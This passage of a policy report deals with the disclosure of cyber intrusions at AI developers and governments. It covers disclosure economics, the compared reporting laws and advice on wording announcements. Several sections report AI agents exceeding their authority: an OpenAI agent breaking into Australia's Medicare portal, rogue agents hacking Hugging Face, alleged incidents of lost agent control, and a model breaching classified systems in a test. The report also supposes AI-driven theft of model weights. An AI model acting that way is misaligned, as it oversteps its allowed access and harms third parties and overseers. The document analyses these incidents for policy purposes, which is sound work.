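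The measure of damage was the fall in a company's share price, adjusted for market movements. Over the month after the news, shares fell by an average of 0.72% at companies that had disclosed promptly and 3.56% at companies that had withheld the news. The withheld attacks were also somewhat worse on an independent severity index. Companies therefore seem to announce the mild attacks and hide the severe ones, as Dye's theory predicts.

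Part of the 3.56% is a penalty for the concealment itself. Among the few companies that published a damage figure, those that had withheld the news lost about 2.3% of their value in the first days beyond what the damage would explain, though the estimate is imprecise. Severe attacks may also be easier for outsiders to find, which would produce some of the same pattern even if companies chose at random what to hide. The sample cannot include attacks that nobody discovered, so the 47 cases are a minimum.

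Amir and colleagues also used Dye's model to estimate how suspicious investors must already be before managers decide to speak. They estimated about 40% (2 × 0.72 / 3.56). The 0.72 is doubled because they assumed that losses are evenly spread, which makes the average disclosed loss half the largest one a manager would disclose. Other reasonable assumptions in the same paper give figures from 20% to 69%, so it is safer to conclude that managers wait for considerable suspicion than to rely on any particular number.

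The figures suggest why silence is attractive. Suppose disclosing a severe attack would immediately cost a company 2% of its value, while being caught hiding it would cost 3.6%. A manager who cares only about the expected loss would stay silent unless the chance of discovery was above 56%. Thieves usually have to use or sell stolen credit card numbers, which tends to expose the theft. The theft of model weights need not be exposed that way, so a developer might reasonably put the chance of discovery far lower.

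Breach notification laws appear to reduce concealment. Companies incorporated in states that required them to notify the attorney general of certain breaches withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19% for companies incorporated elsewhere. But the first figure is based on only 51 attacks, of which about six were withheld. Amir and colleagues still advised regulators to consider tighter disclosure requirements if they want investors to hear about attacks.

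#### OpenAI's breach of 2023

In early 2023, OpenAI had to decide whether to disclose that a hacker had gotten into its internal messaging systems. The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024 from The New York Times, which relied on two people familiar with the incident. According to the newspaper, the hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI built and stored its models.

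OpenAI had told its employees about the incident at a meeting in April 2023, and had also told its board. The newspaper reported that the company did not tell the public because nobody had stolen information about customers or partners. It also did not inform the FBI, because executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government and did not consider the incident a threat to national security.

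The first reason shows that the company was considering its customers' interests. A warning would have been of little use to them because there was nothing they needed to do in response. But details of how a leading laboratory designs its technology could matter to its government and to other laboratories, and neither had any say in the decision.

The second reason depends on OpenAI's own attribution, which is a weakness because the FBI was better placed to find out whether the hacker had ties to a foreign intelligence service. By deciding that the hacker was a private individual and therefore not calling the FBI, OpenAI gave up its best chance of finding out if it was wrong. It may well have been right, and no public evidence suggests otherwise.

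Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, later wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He called the dismissal politically motivated, while the company said his concerns had not led to it. When the story broke, a spokeswoman disputed his description of the incident and said OpenAI had dealt with it and told the board before he joined. This fits Jung and Kwon's pattern, because once the press had reported the bad news, the company had a reason to say the incident was less serious than people might fear. Its answer also confirmed that it had known for over a year.

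The case shows that OpenAI, a leading developer, kept an intrusion from the public for more than a year, and that outsiders drew no conclusions from its silence at the time. It is not evidence that anyone has stolen OpenAI's weights. It also cannot show how common such silence is, because outsiders cannot study intrusions that companies successfully conceal.

#### AI incidents and company filings

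A much larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), looked at what companies tell investors about harm from AI. It compared 9,001 incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings that 328 companies made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It sorted each incident and each warning in the filings into one of 24 types of risk. Two language models did most of the sorting, and the main one agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents.

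For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident. In half of these, no company involved had disclosed the incident's type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. In 44.5%, a company had disclosed it both times, and in 5.2% only afterwards. Companies reported the incident itself in their filings in 33 cases (1.7%).

That last figure covers only what companies reported in filings, so it is not a rate of concealment. The databases draw on media coverage, so nearly all of these incidents were already public, and a company that described one on its own website would not count as having reported it. Companies have to tell investors only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and for a company of Alphabet's size a single incident may not qualify. The study also covers every kind of harm from AI, of which intrusions are a small part. For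 incidents involving security vulnerabilities, companies had failed to disclose that type of risk in between 30% and 42% of cases, a lower share than for most other types.

The study is more useful for showing that outsiders can learn almost nothing about whether an intrusion has occurred from a general warning in a company's filings. A company may state that hackers might attack its AI systems, but companies tend to leave such wording in place after the risk has materialised. Among incidents whose type of risk had appeared in filings both before and after the incident, 45% led to no change in the relevant passage and another 44% led to changes that added nothing about the risk. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

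The study covers only companies that file with the SEC. It leaves out OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. As a result, the record is thinnest for some of the developers whose models are most worth stealing.

### When a government should blame an attacker

A government that knows who attacked it may still keep quiet. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) uses a game to show when this is rational. An attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to publicly blame the attacker. The attacker is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, for example, because the victim can retaliate or exposure would damage its standing.

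A victim gains an amount, *g*, by blaming a vulnerable attacker, but loses by blaming an invulnerable one, because doing so shows that the victim is powerless or provokes a further attack. Silence also harms the victim, for example by making the public angry at a government that seems passive. An informed victim, which knows whether the attacker is vulnerable, should always blame a vulnerable attacker, and should blame an invulnerable one only if silence would do it more harm.

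An uninformed victim has to gamble. Let *v* be the probability it assigns to the attacker's being vulnerable, *C* the cost of blaming an invulnerable attacker, and *n* the cost of silence. On average, blame yields *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C* and silence yields −*n*, so the victim should blame if

*v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*).

If a victim government gains 4 by blaming a vulnerable attacker, loses 6 by misplacing blame and loses 1 by staying silent, it should speak when it sees more than a 50% chance that the attacker is vulnerable. If newspapers then take up the story and the loss from silence rises to 4, the threshold drops to 20%. The government may now do better to accuse even though it has learned nothing new about the attacker. Outsiders should therefore be slow to treat the timing of an accusation as a sign of new evidence.

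Edwards and colleagues apply this to the hacking of the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 American election. The United States was slow to blame Russia and did so as public pressure grew, although President Obama doubted that public shaming would have much effect on Moscow. They give the same explanation for why Syria did not immediately accuse Israel of destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria probably knew who was responsible but had no response that would have hurt Israel.

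The paper's game also explains why a victim might tolerate the theft of an AI model. If the thief already has the weights and the victim cannot punish it, blaming the thief publicly gains the victim little and may reveal how the theft was traced. Tolerating the theft is then rational as long as the public is not angry, and a government can prevent that anger by never mentioning the theft. In the game, getting better at tracing attacks rarely helps a victim deter them, because an attacker that blame cannot hurt has no reason to fear being traced.

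These explanations come after the event, and nobody can measure the harms involved. An analyst can make almost any silence look rational by supposing that blaming the attacker would have hurt the victim more. The paper acknowledges that reasonable values are hard to determine and offers the model as a guide to the questions a government should ask. The model omits the option of announcing an intrusion without naming anyone, which warns other targets and avoids most of the harm of accusing a state that the victim cannot punish. It also excludes accusations that the victim knows to be false, so it cannot help detect them, though the paper notes that countries have an incentive to exaggerate how well they can attack and trace attacks.

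### Sabotage as a deterrent

One proposal for keeping the peace between AI powers would make these decisions harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states can deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

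The argument starts from the fear that a state with AI far more capable than humans could dominate all the others, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Before either happened, rivals would spy on the project, then covertly degrade its training runs, and if that failed they might attack its power supply or bomb its data centres. A state that expects this has little to gain from racing ahead, so it holds back. Proponents believe the leading AI powers are already in roughly this position, and want to make it more stable by clarifying in advance which actions would provoke which response.

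Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as intended. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may be unable to see how close a project is to the point where they should act, so they could miss a breakthrough or attack a project that was nowhere near one. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt, among other things, that sabotage would reliably stop a determined state. A defender can answer that deterrence has never required certainty, and that a serious chance of losing an expensive training run may be enough to discourage a state from risking it. That seems fair for large projects that rivals can see, but it is less persuasive for a state that expects to win quickly or has hidden its project well.

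Covert sabotage complicates disclosure because it resembles ordinary failure. Faulty chips and programming errors also make training runs go wrong, so a victim may not know that it has been attacked. An attack mistaken for a bug deters nobody, so a saboteur who wants to send a warning must let the victim know, probably in private. The victim must then decide whether to tell anyone else.

A state whose AI project had been sabotaged would have strong reasons to keep quiet. By announcing the sabotage, it would admit that its defences had failed and confirm that a rival thought its project advanced enough to attack. Its own public might also demand retaliation, which could start the escalation that the arrangement is supposed to prevent. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Edwards and colleagues note that Iran did not immediately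 blame anyone in public, and suggest that this was rational if it believed that it could not hurt the attackers. Iran may also have been silent at first because it did not yet know why its machines were failing. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, as in Dye's model.

The proposal also creates new reasons to make false claims. A laboratory whose expensive training run has failed could blame foreign saboteurs. A state could pretend that sabotage had crippled its project and continue in secret, or invent an attack to justify striking a rival. A mistaken claim could be just as dangerous. Edwards and colleagues find that an accident or a third party's attack can break the peace between two states when the victim blames the other state. If states routinely threatened sabotage, outsiders would have good reason to ask for technical evidence before believing that an attack caused a failed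 training run. They also could not safely conclude from silence that no attack had happened.

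## Meeting reporting duties: what must be told, to whom and how fast

Some laws require an organisation to report an intrusion to an official body by a deadline. At least seven sets of rules in the United States, the European Union and China could apply to an intrusion at an AI developer. Three are specific to AI, and the other four cover cyber incidents in general. The general rules cover the theft of a model better than two of the three AI laws do.

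### The rules compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles it. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, but according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

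The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets fixed deadlines for doing so. Signing the Code is voluntary (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*), but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's duty another way.

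The general rules include NIS2, which covers cloud and data centre companies in the EU, among many others. The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting duty does not apply until a final rule from CISA takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026. The table shows the proposed rule, which may differ from the final one. Since December 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to announce material cyber incidents. China's national incident-reporting measures took effect in November 2025.

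| Rule | Who must report | Triggering event | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public learn of it? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | Access to, change or copying of weights that causes death or injury; three other kinds of serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police | Only anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
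| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same developers | Much the same list | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports, from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, by type | EU AI Office | Not automatically | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
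| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | National authority or response team | If the authority decides to tell it | For the most important entities, a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| CIRCIA (as proposed) | Larger organisations in critical infrastructure sectors, and some smaller ones | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Only aggregated findings | Subpoena, then a civil suit; knowingly false statements are a crime |
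| SEC rule | Listed companies | Incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgment | Investors, through a public filing | Yes | Action under securities law |
| China's 2025 measures | Network operators in China | Incident rated "relatively major" or worse | One hour for critical infrastructure; four hours for most others | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | Not automatically | Penalties under existing law, heavier if late or false reporting leads to major harm |

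These deadlines also start from different events. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred, and that the 72-hour limit was among the most contentious points in the negotiations. The SEC's four days start once the company judges the incident material, a judgment it must make without unreasonable delay. A company can postpone some of these starting points by investigating slowly, and may never reach any of them if it keeps no logs.

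The American fines are small. SB 53 calls a developer "large" if it and its affiliates have revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2% of that threshold. Smaller developers must report too, but the Act sets no penalty for them. If disclosing a theft cut the value of a $100 billion company by 2%, the loss would be $2 billion, or 2,000 times the maximum fine. The fine alone would hardly change the mind of a manager inclined to stay silent to protect the share price. The European maximum is more serious, since a developer with revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million.

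### A theft with no injury and no outage

Suppose at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026 a developer confirms that someone has copied the weights of its newest model. Nobody has been hurt, and the service is running normally.

SB 53 does not oblige the developer to report this. The Act covers unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Another part of its definition of a reportable incident covers harm from a catastrophe, including property losses above $1 billion. That part might apply if an AI had stolen the weights without human supervision. Even then, such a loss would be hard to prove, because the developer still has the original weights and the Act does not count a fall in the value of its shares as a property loss. New York's law has the same condition of death or injury, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible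 AI Safety and Education Act*.

Injury is an odd condition for reporting a theft. A thief can run the copy in private, so the developer is unlikely to learn that its stolen model has hurt somebody, and a report that arrives after the injury is of little use as a warning. Avoiding a flood of minor reports is a good reason for a high threshold, and the risk that a state list of stolen models could attract spies is a good reason for careful storage, but neither explains why the threshold should be injury. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours of a theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

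State officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Institute for Law & AI, however, found it "far from clear" whether the breach would trigger the Californian law, New York's or a similar one in Illinois. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the original bill, thinks Newsom should have chosen the original.

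The EU Code, by contrast, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes, and it names the exfiltration of model weights as an example. A developer that had signed the Code would have until Saturday 12 December. It might argue that quiet copying caused none of the results by which the AI Act defines a serious incident, such as death, serious harm to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Latham & Watkins also observe that the Code left the criteria for reporting open. But the Code is unlikely to set a deadline for reporting the theft of weights if such a theft never counted, so a signatory should assume that it has to report. A developer that never signed could more easily contest that duty.

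The general rules apply to some developers and not to others:

- *NIS2* would apply if the developer also ran a cloud or data centre service in the EU. An EU regulation of 2024 treats the exfiltration of such a company's trade secrets as significant, and secret weights should qualify. The first warning would be due at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification on Thursday.
- *CIRCIA*, as proposed, would also require a report by Thursday morning, because copying the weights is a substantial loss of confidentiality. The United States has no AI sector on its list, so the developer would have to come under another heading, for instance as a supplier of software to the federal government.
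- *The SEC rule* would apply to a listed developer. If it judged the theft material on the Monday, it would have to tell the public by Friday. But the Attorney General can delay the announcement if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delays run to 30 days, another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances 60 more, or 120 in all.
- *China's measures* would give most developers there until 1 p.m. on the same Monday, provided that the theft was serious enough. One of the tests is a direct loss of 5 million yuan.

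The earlier Chinese AI rules listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) require providers to tell the authorities about illegal content and misuse, which are separate matters from theft.

So by the end of the week, officials in Brussels and Washington might know of the theft, while California's government would have no right to be told. The public would be sure to learn of it only if the developer was publicly listed and judged the theft material, and the Attorney General did not grant a delay.

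### What a legal duty adds to credibility

A regulator can learn more from a developer's silence when the developer has a duty to report. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer knows of a theft. If developers without a duty hide 90% of the thefts they know of, hearing nothing lowers the regulator's estimate only to about 18%. If a duty cuts the share they hide to 40%, hearing nothing lowers it to about 9%. These percentages are invented, but their direction is consistent with evidence from Amir and colleagues, who found that companies withheld fewer attacks where state law required them to notify the attorney general.

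The public gains much less when reports are confidential, because it hears nothing whether there was no theft or the developer reported one on time.

Liability for false statements applies more widely, because it can cover what a developer says in public. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A large developer must also publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights, and it may not mislead anyone about whether it follows that framework. If it announced that all its controls had worked, knowing that a thief had got past one of them, it could owe a penalty even though it had no duty to report the theft. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so the liability deters lies but does little about a developer that searches poorly and sincerely reports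 that it found no evidence.

A large developer could use the same law to bind itself to tell the authorities about any theft of weights. *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, explains that the commitments in a developer's framework are legally binding. If a developer promised in its framework to report such thefts, California could fine it for breaking the promise. The fine would still be small, but the developer would find it harder to explain a concealed theft as a matter of judgment.

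A company that fails to report an incident also risks being exposed by its employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The Act uses a wider definition of an incident to help determine which employees are protected. This definition includes thefts of weights that cause loss of property, but it does not extend what the company must report. The RAISE Act is an exception among such laws because it has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

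A report that a developer files under a legal duty is still the developer's own account. SB 53 requires the reporting form to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use, but it does not require the developer to attach logs or other evidence. Cal OES promises on its portal page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, that submissions are confidential, and the Act exempts them from the state's public records law, although officials may pass them to other parts of government. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers will not be able to use it to check any one developer's account. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, support the law's approach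 but say that California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

A November 2026 lawsuit suggests that officials can learn much more about incidents when they have the power to investigate. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. In his complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that no court has tested these allegations and that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the numbers are right, the public had not heard about roughly two-thirds of the incidents. Some of those may have been too trivial to announce,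 but outsiders cannot judge that without seeing the list.

Governments seldom place themselves under such duties. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and NIS2 does not cover public bodies working on national security or defence. But American federal agencies must tell Congress about a major incident within seven days, and China's measures give central government bodies two hours to report. The Chinese reports stay inside the state, however, and Congress may receive details that it cannot publish. When a government says that nobody has broken into its own AI systems, usually no legal duty makes the claim more believable to foreigners.

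### Early deadlines and staged reports

The usual objection to short deadlines is that they produce wrong reports. In the first days investigators have read only some of the logs, so a company that has to describe the damage will describe what it has found so far. The objection fits Fireworks AI's bulletin of 9 October 2026, which the company published about when a 72-hour deadline would have expired and had to correct a month later. A short deadline also takes up the time of the people trying to get the intruder out.

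Staged reporting addresses much of this by requiring less information at first. Under NIS2, the 24-hour warning must state whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification gives a first assessment of severity, and the final report explains the likely cause. If Fireworks had notified an authority under NIS2 on 9 October, its final report would have been due on 9 November, the day it corrected its account. The EU Code has a similar sequence, with updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. A listed American company that lacks some of the required details when it files must say so, then amend the filing once it has them.

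SB 53 is weaker here because a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report" but does not have to. A first report prepared over 15 days should be more accurate than one written in three, but the state may never learn of an error that the developer finds on the twentieth day.

Reporting in stages does not fully solve the problem. Officials may act on the first version, and a company can use the label "preliminary" to excuse a description it already suspects is too mild. The objection is strongest against the SEC's rule, because investors may trade on the first filing before the company amends it. It is much weaker against a confidential warning limited to the fact that someone got in, because such a warning can help the recipient before anyone knows the extent of the damage.

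### The Medicare portal

An Australian case from 2026 shows where the time goes when a developer has no clear deadline. Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance programme, and the agency Services Australia ran a portal with statistics about it. An OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards, which had the task of researching medical spending, broke into the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages:

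- On 19 June the agent got in and retrieved public and non-public data.
- By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, after a review covering billions of test and training runs.
- On 10 September, another 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, staff noticed it.
- On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

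Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the intrusion on 24 September, Australian time. He complained, "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI therefore knew about the intrusion for at least 29 days before it told the victim. The longest initial deadline in the table, SB 53's 15 days, would have expired on 27 August, and the Code's five days on 17 August. But it is doubtful that any of these rules obliged OpenAI to tell Australia. SB 53 does not apply because nobody was injured, and reports under the Code go to Brussels. Most general cybersecurity laws require the victim to report the intrusion, but Services Australia had not noticed it.

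In OpenAI's defence, its review was very large and the harm appears to have been slight. The agent reached information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and the government's findings as of 24 September were consistent with that.

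The delay is still hard to justify. OpenAI's email described a flaw that let an outsider run instructions on the server without a password. OpenAI knew about the flaw for those 29 days while the people who could fix it were unaware, so anyone else who found it could have used it. A two-line warning in August would have let them fix it, and the details could have followed in September.

A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, the larger part of the delay, because it starts to run only when somebody discovers the incident. Only better monitoring could have shortened that period. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself called in August for the state to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security.

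The Australian government was slow as well. OpenAI had emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public, and the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident only nine days later. A rule that named a contact point and required the government to monitor it around the clock would have saved some of that time. The public learned of the incident two weeks after the email. Officials needed part of that period to confirm the flaw and work on repairs, but staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, according to messages released in November at the request of a senator, Fatima Payman.

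## Wording the announcement and correcting it

A developer or government that discloses an intrusion has to summarize its investigators' findings in a few sentences. A single careless verb can greatly overstate those findings, and the developer or government then has to correct the announcement or risk others noticing the error.

### From "targeted" to "harmed"

Most of what an announcement can claim about an intrusion falls under five verbs, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

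| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Someone scanned the system for weaknesses or tried to break in | Records of the scans or attempts |
| Accessed | Someone got in without permission | A successful login, or commands that the intruder ran inside |
| Copied | Data left the system | Transfer records, or the data turning up elsewhere |
| Altered | Someone changed a model, its training data, its instructions or its hardware | A comparison with a trustworthy earlier state |
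| Harmed | The intrusion caused a loss or an injury | The damage, and proof that the intrusion caused it |

The order of the table is not strict. An intruder can alter a model without copying it, and access alone can cause harm if the owner has to shut down a data centre to remove the intruder. But each move down the table requires new evidence.

"Hacked", "attacked", "affected" and "victim" are risky words because readers can take them to mean any of the five. It is safer to choose the verb separately for each organisation named, using the strongest one that the evidence supports. Each name is a separate claim, so a longer list is more likely to contain an error. If an agency names seven organisations and has a 90% chance of being right about each, independently of the others, the chance that the whole list is right is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

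### Confidence, gaps and the next update

Words such as "likely" need definitions. In 1951 Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, asked colleagues what odds they had meant by "serious possibility", a phrase they had jointly approved, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. ICD 203, a directive that American intelligence agencies now follow, defines "likely" as 55–80% and "very likely" as 80–95%. It also separates the estimated probability of a claim from the analysts' confidence in that estimate, which depends on the quality of their evidence. A developer might think it 70% likely that a criminal gang broke in, but have low confidence in that estimate because it rests on a single internet address.

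An announcement that follows these rules can be short. A developer might write:

> On 3 March we confirmed that someone had logged in without permission to two machines that store our newest model. The intruder had access from 20 February. Our traffic records for both machines cover that whole period and show 2 gigabytes leaving in total. The model is about 1,000 gigabytes. We have not yet checked one backup system. We do not know who the intruder was. We will publish an update by 10 March, whether or not we have learned anything new.

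The developer claims only that the intruder gained access. On copying, it gives figures instead of the phrase "no evidence", so readers can see why a theft of the whole model from those two machines is implausible. If investigators later find that the intruder took the model from the backup system, the developer will have to report that but won't have to retract its earlier statement. The promised date for an update also lets outsiders treat a missed update as a warning.

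An intruder also reads the announcement, and may learn from it which system the investigators have not yet examined. To prevent this, the developer can admit that the gap exists but stay vague about which system it is, as above.

After hackers got into its email during the SolarWinds campaign, the US Justice Department similarly separated what it knew, that they had compromised accounts, from what it assumed about how much they had read. In January 2021 it estimated that they had potentially accessed about 3% of its mailboxes. That July it named the federal prosecutors' offices where they had compromised at least one account, and explained that other organisations could use such details to prepare. It believed that the hackers had access from 7 May to 27 December 2020, and Fox News reported that the department was investigating as if they had gained broad access to emails and attachments.

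### The victims of QTFY

Five years later the same department was less careful. On 26 August 2026 it announced the seizure of three internet domains used by QTFY, a hacking group employed by a private company in Nanjing. The group had built two tools for Chinese state hackers. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and tried to break into them, and QTRouter disguised the origin of attacks by routing them through hijacked home routers and other devices.

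Peoples Gazette's *Justice Department, FBI seize platforms used by China state-sponsored hackers* (2026) reported that the Justice Department's press release listed seven federal bodies among the victims of QTFY's intrusions: NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Departments of Energy, Justice, and Health and Human Services (HHS). News outlets accepted this account. ITPro's *US claims Chinese hackers breached Justice Department, Federal Reserve, NASA* said the group had "successfully breached" these agencies, and The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* also reported breaches at multiple federal agencies.

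The FBI had chosen its words better in the sworn affidavit supporting the seizures. Vicens and Satter (2026), in *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*, report that the FBI described the seven as "targeted" since at least 2018. It alleged actual intrusions in September 2024 at three Energy Department national laboratories, NIH, another HHS agency and an American maker of security devices, and called these six "victims". In a footnote, it explained that the attempt on NASA failed because NASA had already patched the software.

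Anyone who read the affidavit could therefore have caught the error on the first day. Defense One's *FBI disables China-linked hacking tools used against US agencies* (2026) pointed out that the FBI had not claimed that every attempt succeeded, and gave NASA as the example. In its press release of 26 August, NSA (2026) wrote only of "targeted" sectors and named no agency as a victim. The mistake probably arose when someone summarised the affidavit for the press, since the investigators' documents do not contain it.

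On 28 August the department changed the text to describe the agencies as "among the targets of QTFY". It added a note at the bottom saying the edits made sure the release "accurately reflects the government's allegations in the affidavit". The department told Reuters that "all were targeted but only some were compromised".

The new wording did not identify which agencies the hackers had got into. Reuters could not immediately work it out either, according to Fakti.bg's *Chinese Hacking Attack on US Government Agencies*, which carried an early version of the story. Most of the answer was already public, in the affidavit and in FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a technical advisory published on the day of the seizure. (CNMF is the Cyber National Mission Force, a military unit.)

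| Named as a victim on 26 August | What the affidavit and the advisory support |
|---|---|
| NASA | Attempts in August 2019, which failed |
| Senate | Scanned in March 2026; the hackers did not get in |
| Federal Reserve | Targeted in August 2019; no outcome given |
| Justice Department | Targeted in August 2019; no outcome given |
| Energy Department | Scanned in May 2018 without success; intrusions at three national laboratories in September 2024 |
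| HHS | Scanned in March 2020 without success; intrusion at its Health Resources and Services Administration in September 2024 |
| NIH, which is part of HHS | Intrusion in September 2024 |

The claim of an intrusion therefore still stood for three of the seven names. The advisory records only that QTFY "used exploit" against the Federal Reserve and the Justice Department. That phrase cannot mean that QTFY got in, because the same entry covers the failed attempt on NASA. The agencies also describe their list as a sample, so it does not rule out further intrusions. The Justice Department had named itself as a victim, but its correction left readers unsure whether QTFY had ever broken into the department's network.

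Even the surviving claims are limited. The published allegation about the national laboratories is only that intruders gained access. According to the news site The Bureau, investigators traced the intrusions of September 2024 to one internet address, and a month later one of the domains that the government has now seized pointed to that address. The advisory does not list anything taken from the laboratories. Writing that QTFY had stolen AI research from them would repeat the department's mistake, this time with the claim in the next row of the table.

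The agencies do say that QTFY copied data from more than 300 organisations in another set of intrusions, in May 2024, by exploiting a newly published flaw in Check Point security equipment. Defense One and The Bureau, which both summarise the affidavit, place all of these organisations in the United States, but the advisory's figure of more than 300 covers organisations "in the United States and around the world". The department's correction did not address that difference.

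The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026) connects the correction to China's protest. Before the correction, China's embassy had accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear or discredit China". But nothing published shows that the protest prompted the correction, and the footnote about NASA was reason enough for one.

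The correction left the main claim intact. The technology company Lumen had tracked the same infrastructure for about a year, so the case did not rest on the government's word alone. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, treated the operation as real a week after the correction and wrote of the hackers' "targets". Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*, also considers the underlying case substantial. She adds that such corrections are rare because federal agencies usually word their cyber announcements conservatively, and that being targeted is almost routine for them.

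The original claim also remained in places the department could not edit. On 23 October, eight weeks after the announcement, the Peoples Gazette article still listed all seven bodies as victims.

### Mythos and the classified networks

A true account of a security test can also turn into a false report of an intrusion. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, recounted part of a private briefing from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Rudd had told him that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours".

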